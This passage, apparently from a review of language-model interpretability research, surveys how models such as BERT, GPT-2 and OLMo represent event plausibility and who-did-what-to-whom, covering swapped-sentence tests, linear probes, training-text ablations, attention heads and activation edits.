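The main set has 391 items, each in an active and a passive version. In 128, swapping the nouns usually produces an impossible event, as with the teacher and the laptop. In 129, both nouns are animate and the swap produces an unlikely event, as with the nanny and the boy. The other 134 are controls in which both orders are plausible ("The cheerleader kissed the quarterback"). A second set has 395 pairs that differ in the object, not the word order ("The actor won the award", "The actor won the battle"). A third set has 38 pairs with two animate nouns and a clear difference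 in plausibility ("The cop is arresting the criminal" and its reverse).

For the next-word models, a sentence's score was the logarithm of its probability. For BERT and RoBERTa, the researchers hid each word in turn and added up the logarithms of the hidden words' probabilities given the rest of the sentence. If a word consisted of several tokens, they also hid its later tokens, which would otherwise have revealed the word. A model got a pair right if the plausible sentence had the higher score. Participants had rated the sentences from 1 to 7 for plausibility or, in the second set, for how typical the event was. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model and the participants got right, using only the active sentences of the main set.

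| | Impossible after swap ("The laptop bought the teacher") | Unlikely after swap ("The boy tutored the nanny") | Unlikely object ("The actor won the battle") | Clearly unlikely after swap ("The criminal is arresting the cop") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| MPT | 97 | 84 | 93 | 89 |
| RoBERTa | 98 | 78 | 91 | 79 |
| BERT | 95 | 77 | 86 | 89 |
| GPT-J | 93 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
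| GPT-2 | 95 | 74 | 88 | 84 |

The models averaged 96% on impossible events and 78% on the first kind of unlikely ones. People scored perfectly on the impossible events partly because the researchers kept only participants who rated the plausible sentences of this kind at least one point higher than the impossible ones. The models' lower score on the unlikely events is also partly due to the sentences themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the two sentences in a pair differed by only 0.38 on average, compared with 0.78 for the impossible events. In a few pairs, people disagreed with the researchers' label. For example, they found it more likely that the dentist assisted the orderly than the other way round.

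Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the models' errors. People had almost no trouble with the pairs in the last two columns, but the models still did worse on them than on impossible events. The last column covers only 38 pairs, so the 89% scores of MPT and BERT there are not reliably below people's. But some errors in the main set are also hard to attribute to ambiguity. For example, only two of the five models scored "The principal scolded the child" higher than "The child scolded the principal."

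Simpler models capture some of this knowledge too. The Structured Distributional Model, which draws on a large network of which nouns occur as subjects and objects of which verbs, reached 90% accuracy on impossible events but dropped to chance on unlikely ones. A small neural network trained on a million words and a simple count of how strongly each noun goes with the verb in its role were also at chance on unlikely events, though they reached 80% and 66% on impossible ones. Only a baseline that compares the object with a typical object for that subject and verb stayed above chance on unlikely events, at 62%. The transformers' advantage is therefore largest where the verb's general requirements aren't enough to judge an event. Among seven next-word models, accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with size, while even the smallest did well on impossible ones.

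### What else moves the scores

Comparing two sentences with the same words hides how little of a sentence's total score depends on plausibility. Suppose "The teacher bought the laptop" scores −30 and its swapped version −36, while "The glazier sealed the skylight" scores −45 and its swapped version −51. In both pairs, the sensible sentence scores 6 points higher. But the impossible sentence about the laptop scores 9 points higher than the sensible one about the glazier, because its words are more common.

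In the study's main set, a sentence and its swapped version tended to score high or low together, with correlations from 0.57 (RoBERTa on impossible events) to 0.95 (BERT on unlikely ones). People's ratings of the two versions of an impossible event correlated at −0.29. Kauf and colleagues rescaled the scores and estimated the separate effects of several factors. For people, making an event unlikely lowered the rating by 0.38, and making it impossible lowered it by another 0.37. For the models, the average drops were 0.07 and 0.13. At least one of word frequency, sentence length and use of the passive also affected each model's scores, but none of these had an overall effect on people's ratings.

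The researchers also tested whether the preferences carry over to other ways of describing an event. Scores for active and passive versions of a sentence correlated at 0.79 to 0.93 in the models and 0.96 in people. For versions with synonyms ("The instructor purchased the computer"), the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.56 in the models, compared with 0.90 in people. The high active-passive correlations are limited evidence that models score the event regardless of its form, because the two versions share their main words, and shared words alone produced correlations of up to 0.95 between opposite events. The synonym correlations are also hard to interpret, because synonyms differ in frequency, which would lower the correlation even in a model that interpreted both sentences correctly. The models were about as accurate on passive pairs as on active ones, which is better evidence that they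 handle the passive, because they must score "The teacher was bought by the laptop" lower than the plausible version even though the teacher comes first.

Models do much worse when plausibility conflicts with another cue. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models from families such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" is odd but possible. "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" is impossible, although brakes are more closely related to cars. Every model scored at or below chance on pairs of this kind, giving the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse.

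The swapped sentences avoid this problem because both versions contain the same related words. A model could do well on them and still give relatedness too much weight, as in the first section's invented odds for a model that counts the evidence from the words several times. The English test used only 154 sentence pairs and one kind of impossibility, an inanimate agent. Even so, chance or a flaw in one model is unlikely to explain a failure that 35 models share.

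### Plausibility inside the hidden states

A sentence's probability reflects everything that affects word choice, so it may hide a distinction that the hidden states contain. Kauf and colleagues trained linear probes to separate plausible from implausible sentences, using a single hidden state to summarize each sentence. In the middle and late layers, the probes separated possible from impossible events about as well as probes that had access to the human ratings, but they were less accurate on unlikely events. Probes trained only on impossible events lost accuracy on unlikely ones, which fits the idea that they had learned to detect little besides broken selectional restrictions.

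Their test across active and passive sentences bears directly on whether models combine word order with knowledge of likely events. A probe trained only on active sentences did badly on passive ones, and in early layers it scored below chance. It had probably learned that a sentence is plausible if the living participant comes first, whereas in a plausible passive the living participant usually comes second. A probe trained on both forms did as well on each form as a probe trained only on that form.

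Having the living participant first makes an active sentence plausible and a passive one implausible. If the state contained only one number for whether the living participant comes first and another for whether the sentence is passive, a linear probe couldn't classify all four combinations correctly, because it can only add the numbers up with fixed weights. The probe's success on both forms therefore suggests that the model had already combined the word order, the nouns and the construction before the probe read the state. The experiment doesn't show whether the model later uses this combined information.

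More recent models support the idea that hidden states separate events better than probabilities do. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models of up to 13 billion parameters. They sorted events into four categories, which they illustrate with ways of chilling a drink: using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences and subtracted the state at the final full stop of one sentence from that of the other. The average of these differences is a direction in the hidden states:

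direction = average of (state for category A − state for category B)

To classify a new pair, they multiplied each sentence's state by the direction, entry by entry, and added up the products. They assigned the sentence with the larger total to category A.

The sentences that defined the directions came from *Shades of Zero* (2025), which found that people reliably distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they rated the likelihood of both as close to zero. Lepori and colleagues then tested the directions on other collections, including the swapped sentences of Kauf and colleagues. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did. This also held for pairs that contrasted a related but impossible word with an unrelated but possible one. The probabilities in the parking ticket test had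 failed on pairs of this kind. In smaller models, the results were mixed, and probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events.

The directions also matched people's uncertainty. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to predict what share of people would call an event possible, using either the directions in Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) or its sentence probabilities. Only 5% of people said it was possible to "clean a cloud". The prediction was 9% from the directions and 57% from the probabilities. For "stay awake for 5 days", 53% of people said it was possible, and the predictions were 67% from the directions and 63% from the probabilities. When the duration changed from 5 hours to 5 days to 5 years, the prediction from the probabilities stayed nearly the same, while the prediction from the directions fell from 94% to 25%.

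The distinctions appeared in a regular order, both through the layers and during the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Inconceivable events separated from the others first, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Again, broken selectional restrictions were distinguished early and finer differences late. The experimenters used labelled examples to choose the directions, so these results show that the information can be read from the model's internal states, but the evidence that changing a state along such a direction changes what the model writes is still preliminary.

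### Basic knowledge applied to a context

All of these tests use isolated sentences, and a model could sometimes pass them by having met a similar sentence in training. "The fox chased the rabbit" is more common than its reverse in any large collection of text. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, designed a benchmark in which the same sentence is plausible in one context and implausible in another. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences:

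- context 1: "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left."
- context 2: "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right."
- target 1: "The piano is right of Ali."
- target 2: "The piano is left of Ali."

A model gets full marks if

P(target 1 | context 1) > P(target 1 | context 2) and P(target 2 | context 2) > P(target 2 | context 1)

and half marks if only one holds. A model that ignored the context would get 50%.

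The benchmark has 4,374 items in 11 areas of everyday knowledge, from social relations to the properties of materials. The best of 20 open models, an instruction-trained Falcon with 40 billion parameters, scored 80%, while people scored 95%. The models scored highest on social interactions (86% on average, compared with 100% for people) and lowest on spatial relations (62%, compared with 96%). A baseline that only added up fixed word representations scored 39%. It can't distinguish the two versions of the many items that swap two participants, because both versions contain the same words in a different order.

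Two further results suggest caution about any single score. Replacing the names, objects and places in the items, which should make no difference, changed some models' accuracy by up to 7 points. Comparing sentence probabilities nearly always gave higher scores than asking the models to rate the sentences, and some models gave every item the same rating. The models tested are open models from 2024 and earlier, so the 15-point gap between the best of them and people is weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026. Researchers still use the benchmark for small models. *Baby Scale* (2026) applies it to models trained on the language addressed to individual children, after removing every item containing a word that was not in the training text.

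### Changing the training text

None of these experiments shows which part of the training text a model's knowledge came from. To find out, researchers change the text and retrain the model. The main experiments of this kind concern grammar, where it is easier to identify which sentences to remove. They are relevant to events because they show how stored frequencies compete with cues in the sentence, and whether a model can learn a pattern from related patterns.

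In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT from scratch on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested how well it chose between singular and plural verbs. In natural sentences, it chose the wrong form 3.3% of the time if the subject and verb had appeared together in a training sentence, and 8.8% if they never had. A model that had only memorised pairs would do no better than chance on the second group. In nonsense sentences such as "The cities of chaperones play a long history", where only the subject shows which form is right, the error rates were 15.6% and 17.6%. So BERT had learned something close to a general rule for matching verbs to subjects.

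But frequency mattered a lot. In the nonsense sentences, the error rate was 2.2% when the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common in training as the other form, and 62.5% when the other form was at least 16 times as common. For example, "combat", which is also a noun, occurs 102 times as often as "combats", so sentences that need "combats" are hard.

To test whether frequency causes the errors, the team removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, then put some back in controlled numbers. When the singular and plural forms were equally common, errors fell steadily as the number of examples of each form rose from 1 to 10,000. Probes on the hidden states showed that BERT had not learned whether the rarest forms were singular or plural. It needed between 10 and 100 examples of a form to learn this. When the researchers held one form's frequency constant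 and made the other more common, errors on the first form rose, although the probes could still tell whether it was singular or plural just as well as before. BERT chose the more common form even though its hidden states contained the information it needed. This is the same kind of failure as in the brake and explorer examples, and here the experiment shows that training frequency causes it.

Removing examples from the training text can also show what a model learns from indirect evidence. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which pair "a" with a plural noun and put the adjective before the number. They found 2,448 examples, about 0.02% of the sentences in BabyLM, the collection that Kallini and colleagues also used. They removed all of these examples, trained a small next-word model on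 the remaining text, and compared it with one trained on the full text.

Their test compared each good phrase with four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". To prevent common words from deciding the result, they divided the model's probability by the one that word frequencies alone would give:

score = (1 / length) × log [ P(phrase | preceding words) / P(phrase from word frequencies alone) ]

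A model got an item right only if it scored the good phrase above all four faulty ones. The model trained on the full text got 70% right, and the one that had seen no examples got 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, or one half to the fourth power. That assumes the four comparisons are independent, but they all involve the same good phrase. If the five scores were in random order, the good phrase would rank first one time in five, so 20% is a fairer figure. Both models scored well above 20%.

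Removing more of the training text showed where this knowledge came from. The model became worse at the unseen phrase when its training text also lacked sentences that treat a quantity as singular, such as "6 months is a long time" and "a few plums", and the phrase's probability fell by 36.5% on average. Making adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" also made the model worse. Removing an equal amount of random text did less harm, and removing phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" had almost no effect, although these look more like the unseen phrase. When the 2,448 examples stayed in, the other removals mattered much less. Models also learned more from examples with many different adjectives and nouns than from a similar number with few.

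Learning a form from related forms doesn't guarantee learning its meaning. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) examined the expression "let alone", as in "He can't boil an egg, let alone roast a goose", which implies that roasting the goose is harder. Models trained on BabyLM's text learned some of the rules about where the expression can appear. They scored 4.9% on a test of its meaning, on which a model that understood it should have scored close to 100%. GPT-4.1, which received the test as a direct question, scored 94.0%. The models differed in size and were tested differently, so these scores don't show how much text it takes to learn the meaning.

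These experiments depend on their filters, since a few missed examples could teach the model what it was supposed to work out. To imitate imperfect removal, Misra and Mahowald put 300 examples of an ungrammatical word order into the text and found almost no effect. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) deliberately removed too much when it tested English questions and words such as "himself", but this still removed only 0.22% of the sentences for one and 0.067% for the other. Automatic filters can be unreliable. When *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) rebuilt twelve filters from a 2024 study by Patil and colleagues, the one for passives marked 4.30% of the text, while the original had marked 2.67%.

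That work also used a different method, influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a particular prediction. Researchers using them don't have to guess in advance which constructions are related. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates such functions, still needed filters, and manual checks found problems with them. A filter for words such as "himself" used the software's record of each word's dictionary form and missed many cases. For words such as "ever", which normally need a negative or a question nearby, the automatic analysis of sentence structure became less accurate as the related words got further apart. For both groups, the researchers searched for the exact word forms instead.

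Models also have to learn which sentences to avoid. English speakers say "She moved me" but not "She giggled me", and one theory holds that they learn this by hearing "She made me giggle" instead. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) points out that most experiments with altered training text test what helps a model to generalise, and few test what holds it back. It uses altered training text to test this theory against a rival, in which hearing a verb often in any of its usual patterns is enough to discourage new ones.

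## Do the representations record who did what to whom?

Knowing which events are likely doesn't help a reader interpret "The lawyer saved the author", since either person could save the other. The reader has to work out the roles from word order and construction together, because "The lawyer was saved by the author" begins with the same noun but reverses the roles. Denning and colleagues used sentences like these to test whether learning to predict words is enough to make a model's hidden states reflect thematic roles. They therefore chose models with no later training on human preferences: BERT, the small GPT-2, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Persimmon, an 8-billion-parameter next-word model from 2023.

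Guo, Snefjella and Blank reported the central result for BERT and GPT-2 alone in their 2021 paper, *Do Artificial Language Models Learn Syntax–Semantics Mappings?* Denning and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version with the Cognitive Science Society in 2024, and their April 2025 text covers all four models.

### The swapped sentence and the passive

The first experiment used 94 base sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". The researchers wrote four variants of each and measured how similar the model's state for each variant was to its state for the base sentence.

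| Variant | Words | Form | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The attorney rescued the writer" | near-synonyms | same | same |
| "The author was saved by the lawyer" | same | passive | same |
| "The author saved the lawyer" | same | same | reversed |
| "The attorney was rescued by the writer" | near-synonyms | passive | reversed |

The researchers represented each sentence by one hidden state. In the next-word models, this was the state at the full stop, the first point that can reflect the whole sentence. In BERT, it was the state of a marker that precedes every text and can draw on all the words after it. The researchers rescaled the numbers in each state and computed the cosine similarity *c* as described in the first section. They then applied the Fisher transformation, ½ ln[(1 + *c*) / (1 − *c*)], to make averages over many sentences less biased. It spreads out values close to 1, so 0.90 becomes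 1.47 and 0.99 becomes 2.65.

In all four models, the swapped sentence was closer to the base than the passive was, even though the passive means the same thing as the base. This happened in 95–100% of the sentence sets for BERT, 88–98% for GPT-2, 87–97% for Persimmon and 77–91% for Llama 2 (95% confidence intervals, last layer). The pattern held across layers. The variant with synonyms was further from the base than either of the others, so shared words also mattered more than shared meaning.

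The swapped sentence and the passive both have the author first and the lawyer last. The passive adds "was" and "by", which restore the original roles. Adding these words moved the state further from the base sentence, whereas it should have moved the state closer if roles had a large effect on it.

A simplified calculation shows what this comparison measures. Suppose that a state consists of three perpendicular parts, for the words, the form and the roles, with squared lengths *W*, *F* and *R*. Swapping the nouns reverses the role part, and changing to the passive reverses the form part. The similarities to the base sentence are then

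swapped sentence: (*W* + *F* − *R*) / (*W* + *F* + *R*)

passive: (*W* − *F* + *R*) / (*W* + *F* + *R*)

The passive is closer to the original sentence than the swapped one is only if *R* is larger than *F*. With invented values of 60 for the words, 30 for the form and 10 for the roles, the similarity is 0.80 for the swapped sentence and 0.40 for the passive, even though the state fully records the roles. So the experiment shows that form outweighs roles in these models, but it can't show that the roles are missing.

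The 2021 study compared "Anna invited the composer" with two passive variants. "The composer was invited by Anna" keeps the roles, while "Anna was invited by the composer" reverses them. The variant with reversed roles was no less similar to the original sentence than the other variant. However, it also keeps Anna at the beginning and the composer at the end, so an effect of word position may have cancelled out any effect of roles.

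### What people said about the same sentences

Denning and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate the similarity of pairs of sentences on a scale from 1 to 100, and discarded three people's incomplete answers. Each participant rated one pair of each kind, each built from a different base sentence, along with five unrelated pairs that hid the purpose of the study. The instructions did not mention sentence structure.

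People showed the opposite pattern to the models, rating the passive as more similar to the base sentence than the swapped sentence was. They rated the passive about as similar to the base as the version with synonyms, and the swapped sentence no more similar than the version that changed the words, the form and the roles. The models' result held on just the 24 sentence sets that people rated.

This contrast is clear, but Denning and colleagues acknowledge that they in effect prompted the people and measured the models' internal states. A person asked how similar two sentences are probably thinks about what they describe, and can ignore the extra "was" and "by". A cosine counts every difference between two states, including ones the model would ignore when using them. Denning and colleagues point to earlier brain-imaging work that found roles in people's neural activity using similar classifiers,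 but they didn't collect such data for these sentences.

### Testing on new constructions

If roles occupy only a small part of a state, a comparison of whole states can miss them. The second experiment therefore trained a classifier to find them. This required harder sentences, since in the first experiment a classifier could tell that an active and a passive sentence had the same roles from the order of the nouns and the presence of "by". The new sentences described one person giving something to another, in 12 constructions, including:

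- "The man gave the woman the milk."
- "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman."
- "The woman was given the milk by the man."
- "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man."

Each construction had a second version in which the woman was the giver. With 50 sets of nouns and verbs, this made 1,200 sentences. The researchers treated the recipient as the patient.

They first compared the similarities again, grouping the sentence pairs by how many of three features of form differed: whether the sentence was active or passive, how it expressed the recipient, and whether it began with "It was". Each additional difference made the states less similar. When one feature differed, pairs with the same roles were more similar than pairs with opposite roles in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, as in people's ratings, but not reliably so in BERT. When two or three differed, roles had no reliable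 effect in three of the models, and GPT-2 showed the reverse of the human pattern.

When no feature differed, all four models represented the pairs with opposite roles as more similar than the pairs with the same roles. This part of the comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because some pairs with opposite roles used exactly the same construction with the man and woman exchanged, while pairs with the same roles always differed slightly in construction.

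The classifier labeled pairs of sentences from the same set by whether their roles matched or were reversed. It was a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates two classes. For hidden states, its input was one sentence's state minus the other's. The researchers trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the remaining two, repeating this for all 66 ways to leave out two. Each time, they used 9,000 sentence pairs for training and 200 for testing. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

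A rule that depends on particular positions in the training sentences would often fail on the new constructions. But the nouns and verbs were not new, because all 50 sets contributed sentences to both training and testing. The test therefore measured whether the classifier could generalise to new constructions, but not to new participants.

Most layers scored below 60%. The best was GPT-2's fifth layer, with a 95% confidence interval of 59.4% to 66.7%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were left out, and on nearly 35% of the 66 splits it was no better than chance. The confidence interval is also somewhat optimistic because this layer was chosen as the best of 92 after the results were known.

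The researchers then examined the attention heads. For each head in BERT, they recorded the ten weights between the two people, the verb and the object, leaving out those between the verb and the object. They gave the classifier the weights for both sentences of a pair and ran the same test. The most accurate of BERT's 144 heads, the fifth in layer 11, scored 79%. The table compares its accuracy with that of GPT-2's best layer, with sentence pairs grouped by their number of differences in form.

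| Features of form that differ | GPT-2, layer 5 | BERT, head 5 of layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 80.1 |
| One | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Two | 62.4 | 79.2 |
| Three | 54.2 | 78.4 |

The head's accuracy hardly changed as the sentences became less alike, so it probably didn't depend on a shortcut tied to particular constructions. Its attention weights support this without any classifier. When BERT processed the verb or the object, this head gave more weight to the agent than to the patient. It also gave more weight to the agent when processing the patient than to the patient when processing the agent. These differences held for most of the 12 constructions, whichever grammatical positions the agent and patient had.

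Word order alone can't produce this pattern, because the agent comes first in some of these constructions and last in others. The construction alone can't produce it either, because each one appears with either person as the agent. The head's weights therefore depend on both cues together, as integration requires. The model computes these weights itself, so the classifier can't be what combines the cues.

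### What the human figure measures

The 70.3% figure for people is the share of participants who rated a pair with matching roles as more similar than one with reversed roles, among pairs that differed in one or two features of form. The researchers treat this share as an implicit classification accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 78.5%.

The participants rated how similar sentences were and were not asked who gave the milk to whom. Each person's result depended on comparing two ratings of sentences from different sets, so differences between the nouns, or in how the person used the scale, could reverse the order. If the ratings are normally distributed with equal spread, a score of 70.3% requires an average gap of only about three quarters of a standard deviation between matching and reversed pairs. A participant who understood every sentence could easily give ratings like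 these, because roles are only one of the things that make two sentences seem similar.

The human ratings combined two groups of participants, and because of coding errors the first group saw only 12 of the 50 sets and fewer kinds of sentence pair than planned. The ratings covered only a few combinations of constructions, while the classifier was tested on all of them. The classifier had also learned from thousands of labelled pairs, whereas the participants had no training in comparing roles.

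These figures share only a chance level of 50%, so the 79% doesn't show that BERT's attention head identifies roles better than people do, and GPT-2's lower score doesn't show that its states contain less information than people have. Comparing the ratings with the cosine similarities is fairer, because both measure how much roles affect overall similarity. By that comparison, roles matter more for people than for the models. One version of Denning and colleagues' abstract says that roles influence the models' representations "only weakly", unlike in people. The April 2025 text says "more weakly" relative to people, which fits the evidence better.

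### One state for a whole sentence

Using a single state to represent a sentence is a serious limitation, because a next-word model doesn't need to store the whole sentence at the full stop. Its attention heads can attend to the earlier words later. The researchers also tried averaging the states of all the words, and using the state of the verb in BERT, and found no important difference in the similarity results. But an average can hide a difference confined to two nouns, as in Wu and Khosla's comparison.

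In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) examined seven next-word models, from the larger version of GPT-2 to Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. They trained a small transformer to reconstruct a sentence from only the model's internal state at the full stop. Their simplest sentences had the form "The spy helped the poet", with 16 verbs and 80 nouns that could each fill either role. The trained transformer reconstructed new sentences of this form perfectly, including who helped whom, from all seven models at every layer tested.

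These states therefore contained enough information to tell a sentence from its swapped version. But all the sentences were active, so the first noun was always the agent, and information about word order was enough to pass the test. Scores were perfect even in the first layer after the embeddings, which suggests that the states recorded little more than word order.

McCoy and colleagues then used more varied sentences, including passives, to find out how the information was organised. They tried to approximate the state at the full stop with a formula:

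state ≈ *M* (Σ word vector ⊗ role vector) + *b*

Each word and each role a word can play has its own list of numbers. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the word's list by every number in the role's list, which ties the word to its role. The matrix *M* and the constant list *b* convert the sum of these products into a list the size of a hidden state. A role can be any kind of position in the sentence, so the researchers could compare roles based on counting words from both ends with roles based on grammatical structure.

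The roles based on counting approximated the states at full stops much better than grammatical roles did. This held even when McCoy and colleagues trained new transformers to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence from the state, a task that should have given grammatical roles an advantage. They conclude that these states mainly record the sequence of words.

A record of this kind would explain the results on swapped sentences. "The author saved the lawyer" has three of its five words in the same positions as "The lawyer saved the author", while the passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", has only its first word in the same position. This explanation is an inference, because the two studies used different models. It doesn't require the models to be insensitive to meaning. The information needed to work out the roles is present at the full stop, but the models may combine word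 order and construction elsewhere.

### The limits of a linear classifier

Denning and colleagues accept that roles might be encoded in a way that their linear classifier can't read. They argue that this would be unusual, because linear methods have found many other properties in hidden states, such as sentiment and whether a statement is true. But their classifier had to compare two sentences, which is harder for a linear rule than reading a property of one.

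Suppose that one number in the state is +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. If each of two constructions can have either giver, there are four ways to pair a sentence in the first construction with one in the second. Subtracting the second sentence's number from the first's gives 0 for the two pairs with matching roles, and +2 and −2 for the two with reversed roles. A linear classifier has only one boundary on this difference, so it can tell matching from reversed roles in at most three of the four pairs, or 75%, however clearly the state records the giver.

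This limit disappears if the subtraction always starts with the sentence in which the man is the giver. GPT-2 scored 99.5% on one pair of held-out constructions, so the limit didn't apply there. Its effect on the other scores depends on the order of subtraction. Either way, a low score on comparing sentences is weak evidence that the roles of the individual nouns are hard to read.

The formula of McCoy and colleagues suggests another difficulty. If a state stores the product of a noun and its role, then "the lawyer is the agent" and "the man is the agent" may lie along different directions, and one linear rule may not cover both. A probe on the noun's own state has an easier task, because for every noun it only has to detect whether that noun is the agent.

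### Readable at the noun, minor in the sentence

This difference largely explains why the results fit with those of Papadimitriou and colleagues, whose probes recovered a noun's grammatical role from its own state even in swapped sentences. A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can learn to ignore the parts of the state that don't help. In the invented state with squared lengths of 60, 30 and 10, a linear probe could read the role part correctly nearly every time, as long as sentences vary little along that direction for other reasons. But the role part makes up only a tenth of the state's squared length, so it has little effect on the cosine.

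Grammatical roles are also easier to find than thematic ones. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the author is the grammatical subject but not the agent. A probe that recognises the subject may wrongly pick the author as the one who did the saving unless it also accounts for the passive. The noun probes show that word order affects the states of individual nouns, but not that those states record who did the action across different constructions.

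Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tested roles more directly with questions about natural sentences, such as "Who took a walk?" for "The dog took a long walk in the park". They trained four models from scratch to predict the next word, using about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. The models had between 0.4 million and 57 million parameters in their transformer layers. They then froze those layers and trained a simple component to mark the words that answered each question. The token embeddings could still change, partly because the model had to learn the meaning of a marker between the question and the sentence. As a control, they ran the same procedure on models with random, untrained layers.

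They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that were marked. The frozen models scored from 36.4 for the smallest to 44.7 for the largest, against 24 to 26 for the random ones. Training the whole model on the task raised the scores to between 44.6 and 65.8. So word prediction had given the models useful information about roles, but the frozen layers supplied much less than the whole model could learn.

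These sentences came from ordinary text, where word meanings are often enough to identify the roles. For example, a walk can't take a dog. The scores therefore don't show how much the models relied on grammar, which is why Denning and colleagues chose people who could plausibly swap roles. The same problem affects much of the earlier work that found thematic roles in hidden states.

### The other models and the heads

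The analysis of attention heads covered only BERT because its method needed weights in both directions between words, and the heads of a next-word model can use only earlier words. At "gave" in "The man gave the woman the milk", for example, such a model can assign weight to "man" but not to "woman". The absence of results for GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon is therefore not evidence that their heads ignore roles.

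The comparison between BERT's heads and its hidden states also differed in which tokens it used. The head analysis used the attention weights between the verb, the two people and the object, whereas the main analysis of hidden states used the marker at the start of the text. When a head gives weight to the agent while processing the verb, it adds information to the verb's hidden state, and that information may never reach the marker in a usable form. The contrast therefore doesn't show that the roles found in the heads are missing from all the hidden states.

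All four models were also trained only to predict words. Denning and colleagues excluded models later trained on human judgements because they wanted to isolate what text alone can teach. This suited their purpose, but their results can't be extended to the chat models of 2026. The roles didn't become more prominent in the hidden states as model size increased from about 110 million to 8 billion parameters, but the larger models also differed in their training text and design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

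### Changing states to change the roles

After probing the models, Griffiths and Musolesi switched off the feed-forward units that responded most strongly to agents. This made the small models worse at the task and the larger ones better. They suggest that the information becomes more widely distributed as models grow. The largest of these models had about 80 million parameters, including embeddings, compared with BERT's 110 million, so the result may not apply to bigger models.

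*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used activation patching on pairs of sentences in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The model received "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which "actor" naturally completes. The researchers replaced one internal state at a time with the corresponding state from a text that began with "the linguist" instead. The replacement affected the answer most at the subject's position in early layers and at the final word in later layers. Information about who did the seeing had therefore moved to the position where the model completes the passive.

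This shows that the model uses a participant's identity across an active and a passive sentence. But the model could also succeed by repeating the person the second sentence hasn't yet mentioned. The patch replaced an actor with a linguist but didn't change the roles. Testing the roles themselves would require swapping them between the same two people without changing the words.

McCoy and colleagues came closer to this with GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. They prompted it in a chat format to perform tasks such as turning active sentences into passives. Using their formula, they subtracted the part of each state that tied a word to one grammatical position and added the part for another. For example, they edited the states for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" so that the model would respond as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, including ones for arithmetic,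 logic and computer code, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

For changes in structure, editing only the states of the word that moved worked much less well than also editing the states of later words. When one word was replaced with another, editing only that word's states worked almost as well as the larger edit. So in GPT-OSS, information about a word's identity is mostly in that word's own states, while information about sentence structure is spread over many words. A method that reads a single token is likely to miss some of the information about structure.

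The researchers also checked whether their edits merely changed a word's position. Moving "popular" from the tutor to the librarian in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" takes it from fifth place to eighth. The same shift in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" has a different grammatical effect, because the librarian is part of the phrase that describes the tutor. If the edits changed only position, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other.

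Edits applied to the matching kind of sentence succeeded at least 94% of the time. Mismatched edits succeeded at most 7% of the time for sentences with phrases such as "behind the tutor", but up to 61% of the time for sentences with clauses such as "who the professor stops", so position still had some influence. The edits moved adjectives and other descriptions between participants, but none reversed which person was the agent and which the patient.

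## How does the model's reading change as a sentence unfolds?

Most of the experiments described so far examined a model's states after the last word of a sentence. People start interpreting a sentence well before it ends, and their first reading is sometimes wrong. "The dog found in the park" seems at first to mean that the dog found something, until "was covered in mud" shows that somebody found the dog. Tracking such a change inside a model requires a measure of sentence structure that works on incomplete sentences and can change with each new word.

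### Reading a parse tree from hidden states

Linguists often draw a sentence's structure as a parse tree. In the kind used here, the main verb is at the top and every other word is attached below the word it belongs to. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the top. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "was" has depth 0, "chef" has depth 1 and "store" has depth 4, even though "store" is right next to "was". A reader who looked only at neighbouring words would conclude that the store was out of food.

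Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these depths in hidden states. Their probe multiplies a word's state *h* by a matrix *B*, which gives a new list of numbers, each of them a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. The squared length of this new list (the sum of the squares of its entries) is the estimated depth:

estimated depth of word *i* = |*B* *h*ᵢ|²

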